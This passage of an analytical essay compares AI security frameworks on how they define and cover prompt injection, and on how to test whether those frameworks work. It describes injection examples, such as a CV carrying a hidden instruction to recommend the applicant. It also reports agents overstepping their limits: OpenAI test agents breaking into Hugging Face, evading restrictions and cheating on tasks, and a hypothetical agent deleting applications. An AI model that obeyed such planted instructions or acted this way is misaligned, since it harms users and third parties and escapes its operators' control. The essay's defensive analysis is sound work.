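The first four documents impose no requirements. The UK Code and the ETSI standard contain requirements for those who choose to follow them, but neither has a provision about this attack. Only the EU draft could both define the attack and provide a presumption of conformity, and the law it supports will not apply to recruitment software until December 2027, nearly five years after the paper.

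The delay occurred even though the defences were already known. In July 2023 OWASP advised developers to limit the model's privileges, require the user's approval for changes, separate untrusted content from the user's instructions, and treat the model itself as an untrusted user. NIST's identity principles of October 2026 use similar ideas. OWASP also gave the example of a CV with a hidden instruction that gets a model to recommend the applicant, 34 months before the public draft of a standard that would apply to recruitment programs.

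OWASP worked quickly, but its early list was unstable. More than 100 people contributed to the July draft, but the group had existed for only a month, and its leader called the text a "preview". The sixth entry changed from Permission Issues in the draft to Sensitive Information Disclosure in version 1.0. Volunteers can reorganise a list in a month, but companies would struggle to design products around a legal standard that changed so quickly.

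The table may also make the delay look more harmful than it was. Least privilege was already a mandatory control for US federal systems before anyone had described indirect prompt injection, so some defenders had a relevant duty from the start. In ATLAS version 2026.07, MITRE still labels the indirect form "Demonstrated" and the direct form "Realized", which means its record had no confirmed case of a hostile actor using the indirect form in a real incident. Victims may have missed or concealed such attacks, so the label is weak evidence that the slow standards did little harm, and no evidence that they will do little harm once companies give agents more power.

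### What counts as prompt injection?

The main definitions agree that the attack's instructions arrive in data the system processes, not in what the user types, but they differ on whether anyone has to intend harm. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* includes cases where a user triggers unexpected behaviour by accident, and its description of the indirect form mentions no attacker. Both definitions in CEN-CENELEC's draft EU standard include an attacker.

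| Source | Who is behind it? | Where are the instructions? | What makes it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues | An adversary | Data the system is likely to retrieve | The adversary plants prompts to exploit the system |
| ATLAS | An adversary | A separate data channel, such as a website or database | The model takes in the adversary's prompt |
| NIST's taxonomy | A third party | Material the system will read | The third party hides instructions for the system to carry out |
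| OWASP, 2025 | Anyone | Websites, files and other outside sources | The model's behaviour changes in an unintended or unexpected way |
| prEN 18282 | An attacker | Data the system later processes as input | The attacker tries to make the system act contrary to its intended use |

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant only to summarize a colleague's email. The email, written for a human reader, says "please forward this to the sales team," and the assistant forwards it. This is prompt injection under OWASP's definition and an ordinary malfunction under the other four.

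The last column matters when people count attacks. If a company receives 1,000 emails with hidden instructions and the assistant ignores all of them, there were 1,000 attacks under the EU draft, because it defines an attack as an attempt. Under OWASP's definition there were no injections, because the assistant's behaviour never changed. A regulator and a security team could therefore both correctly report very different numbers for the same mailbox.

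OWASP's wide definition of prompt injection also makes one of its findings harder to explain. In the 2026 edition, an injection can still come from a legitimate user as well as a malicious one, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Including accidents should raise the number of recorded injections, yet prompt injection would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. OWASP's classifiers may have assigned many of the accidents to other risks, such as Excessive Agency.

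The term "poisoning" causes similar confusion. Under the EU draft, a doctored document can count as both data poisoning and prompt injection. MITRE has a separate entry called RAG Poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a collection of documents that a model searches. The entry notes that this material may contain a prompt injection. In 2023, OWASP described the data source in an indirect injection as "poisoned". The same document could therefore appear under three headings, and a team that looked up only one might miss some of the defences.

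### What a crosswalk loses

A crosswalk is a table that links entries in one framework to those in another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those from NIST, ISO and MITRE. It can save a company a lot of work. For example, a bank that already follows an ISO standard can look up which of its existing measures apply to an AI agent and which measures it still needs.

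However, a simple link doesn't show how far two entries overlap. OWASP's Prompt Injection and MITRE's LLM Prompt Injection appear to match, but the forwarded sales message falls under only the first. A link also doesn't show which entries are legally binding. One row might connect an OWASP risk to an ATLAS description, an ETSI recommendation and an article of the AI Act, though only the article is law.

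A crosswalk can also fail to show how well a control works against a risk. SI-10, the US government's control on checking inputs, is a poor fit for prompt injection, but a reader who sees the two listed together might assume that the problem is solved.

The crosswalk is also hard to maintain, because 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks make 1,275 possible pairings and MITRE changes ATLAS every month. A more informative crosswalk would give the version of each document and show whether two entries are equivalent, one contains the other, or they only overlap.

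### Coverage studies

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on what the frameworks leave out. It scores 16 frameworks against a list of 193 threats to AI agents, and counts a threat as covered if a framework offers at least moderate guidance on it, meaning a score of 2 or 3.

OWASP's work on agents covered the most threats, with at least moderate guidance on 126 (65.3%), but that still left out about a third of the list. ATLAS covered 102 (52.8%) and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 94 (48.7%). Strong guidance was much rarer, and OWASP got the top score on only 28 threats and ATLAS on 19.

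These percentages depend heavily on how the list divides threats. Only seven of the 193 threats concern injection, while data leakage, unpredictable behaviour and the exploitation of trust have 34 each. A framework with nothing on injection could still score 96%, even though injection attacks worked on every model in the Gray Swan contest. A list with more entries on injection might rank the frameworks differently. The scores date from early 2026, and MITRE has added agent techniques since.

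Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, avoided making a new list. They took 52 ATLAS case studies and checked how well OWASP's LLM list described them. They found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of gap:

- Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the ATLAS cases.
- Some weaknesses were specific to one type of data, such as images or audio.
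- OWASP's list did not capture attackers' preparations.

The last gap follows from the purpose of OWASP's list, which is to describe weaknesses in an application. An attacker who trains a practice copy of a model on their own hardware doesn't touch the application, so a developer loses little by not having an entry for it, though an investigator might want one. The first gap could mean that a risk is rare, or that nobody has sent MITRE a case.

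*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) searches sources outside the two frameworks, including the AI Incident Database, research papers and vulnerabilities mentioned in public code projects, for threats missing from ATLAS. This is a better way to find blind spots than comparing two catalogues that may share them, though it can't find attacks that nobody has reported.

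Vendors also assess rival frameworks. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds gaps in ATLAS's coverage of harmful content, attacks through images and sound, and coordination between agents. Cisco was introducing its own framework, so it had a reason to emphasise these gaps. At least the gap on images and sound is now only partial, since the current ATLAS file describes instructions hidden in an image's pixels and in the data attached to audio files.

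Cisco also criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead. A catalogue of possible future attacks would give earlier warning and probably score better in a coverage study. But it would also contain more threats that never materialise, which would take up defenders' time.

### Agents that cause harm without an attacker

The draft EU standard defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties". The drafters took this definition from the introductory part of the AI Act, so they didn't choose its limits freely. It covers an outsider who hides an instruction in an email, but not the incidents of 2026, in which agents exceeded their permitted scope without being manipulated by an outsider.

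OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. Ordinary security rules applied for Hugging Face because this was an outside intrusion, but for OpenAI the cause was inside its own test, and the draft's definition of cybersecurity doesn't cover that. The draft covers high-risk systems, so it probably wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's test agents anyway. But the same problem could arise in a high-risk system, for example if a recruitment agent deleted applications it had only been asked to sort.

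CEN-CENELEC's definition of an incident is wider and doesn't mention an attacker. It covers any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or its assets. Deleting the applications could count as an incident if they were among the system's assets, even though preventing such accidents falls outside the definition of cybersecurity. If the agent damaged another company's system instead, that might not count as an incident under the draft, because the assets would belong to someone else.

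ATLAS has a similar limit. MITRE describes each of the 16 tactics as something an "adversary" is doing. A security team could treat its own agent as the adversary, because a tactic such as Initial Access applies to a break-in no matter who carries it out. The team could then use the tactics to reconstruct the agent's steps, but not to explain why an agent with no hostile instructions took the first step.

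OWASP covers this case more directly. The tenth risk on its agentic list, Rogue Agents, covers agents that act outside their assigned role. Excessive Agency, on the LLM list, covers harmful actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs. Only the manipulated outputs require an attacker. OWASP advises giving a model fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions, which would limit the recruitment agent's mistakes. It would have done less at OpenAI, where agents got around their restrictions.

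A restriction therefore has to be enforced while the agent is running. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, to extend its guidance towards this kind of enforcement. The document is called a standard, but OWASP's adoption did not make it a formal one.

NIST's documents differ in whether they cover problems that arise without an attacker. Its taxonomy is about attacks, so it does not naturally cover actions an AI system takes unprompted. But CAISI asked about uncompromised agents in January 2026, and the voluntary incident practices published that October cover unexpected behaviour during training and testing. The older control on least privilege also works without an attacker, because it limits what a program can reach regardless of why the program might misuse its access.

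This problem could reasonably be left to safety rules. It often arises from how developers train a model or set its tasks, which security specialists may know little about. METR, for example, linked much of the cheating in the OpenAI test to impossible tasks. A test with hostile emails wouldn't reveal that problem, since an agent might resist every injection and still exceed its instructions when a task gets difficult. The AI Act also treats human oversight and resistance to errors separately from resistance to attacks, and the draft states that it doesn't replace the rules on oversight.

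That argument works for the causes of the behaviour but less well for containing it. When the email assistant sends passwords to a stranger, the first alarm may look the same whether the assistant obeyed a hidden instruction or misread a genuine request. The company has to stop the message and withdraw the assistant's access before it knows which happened. Isolation, logs and narrow permissions help in both cases. If the safety rules leave containment to the security standard, and the security standard covers only attacks, nobody may test whether the containment stops an agent acting on its own.

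A sensible division would be for safety rules to make such behaviour less likely and for security rules to limit the damage. CEN and CENELEC could do this without changing the legal definition, by including unprompted actions in the tests of access limits and shutdown.

### What would show that a framework works?

The OWASP GenAI Security Project reports more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 LLM list within 48 hours. That shows strong interest, but not how many people read the list or changed a product because of it. The coverage studies compare frameworks with lists, cases and each other. Neither kind of evidence compares organisations that use a framework with similar ones that don't, so neither can show that adoption leads to fewer successful attacks.

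Other kinds of study could get closer to an answer:

| Study | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of use | How many organisations say they follow a framework | "Follow" can mean anything from reading a summary to redesigning a product |
| Audit | Whether the recommended measures are in place | A measure can be in place and still fail |
| Test before and after adoption | Whether attacks succeed less often than before | Something else may have changed at the same time |
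| Incident records | How much known harm users suffer | Better detection can increase the number of reports |
| Randomised trial | Whether the framework caused a difference | It takes many products and skilled testers |

A simple before-and-after test of a framework can mislead if the underlying model also changes. In Gray Swan's results, the collected attacks worked much less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that adopted OWASP's list in the same month it switched models might have credited the list with an improvement that came from Google. A fair test would keep the model the same or also test a comparable product whose developers had not used the list.

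Incident records can also make useful training look ineffective. Suppose a company finds two prompt injections in the year before it trains its staff with ATLAS and six in the year after. Attacks may have tripled, or the staff may have learned to recognise attacks they used to miss. To tell the difference, the company would need to search the earlier logs again with its new methods.

A randomised trial would show most clearly whether a framework helps. Researchers could give OWASP's list to a randomly chosen half of a group of development teams, then have red teamers attack all the finished products without knowing which teams had used it. Suppose the red teamers could hijack 60% of the products built without the list and 40% of those built with it. The trial would need about 95 products in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A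 trial of that size would be expensive, but a government or a large industry group could realistically run one. Keeping the control group from using the list might be difficult because its advice is so widely available.

### Shared words and ticked boxes

A shared vocabulary has benefits whatever the result of such a trial. The companies and researchers who answered CAISI's request could discuss the same attacks under the same names. OWASP could sort thousands of incident records only because it had categories to put them in. Without agreed names, two victims of the same method might never learn that they had been attacked in the same way. The differences between the definitions reduce these benefits but don't eliminate them.

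The danger is that companies will treat the names as a checklist. In June 2026 OWASP introduced a maturity framework for agent security, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as a way to close the gap between the agents organisations deploy and the governance those agents need. Managers can use it to see where to improve. But checking that a company has a policy on prompt injection is easier than finding out whether the policy stops any injections, so a company that wants a high score quickly has a reason to start with written policies.

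Thoughtworks associated box-ticking with teams that lack a shared vocabulary. A list of attacks can prompt a team to ask better questions, but a score based on the same list can encourage the team to stop asking once it has ticked every box.

Replacing the tick with a test result would reduce this danger. The company could record that 200 varied attacks failed to make the email assistant send any messages to outside addresses, rather than that the assistant has an injection filter. If the attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, 200 failures would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker with 50 tries would have a 53% chance of getting through at least once.
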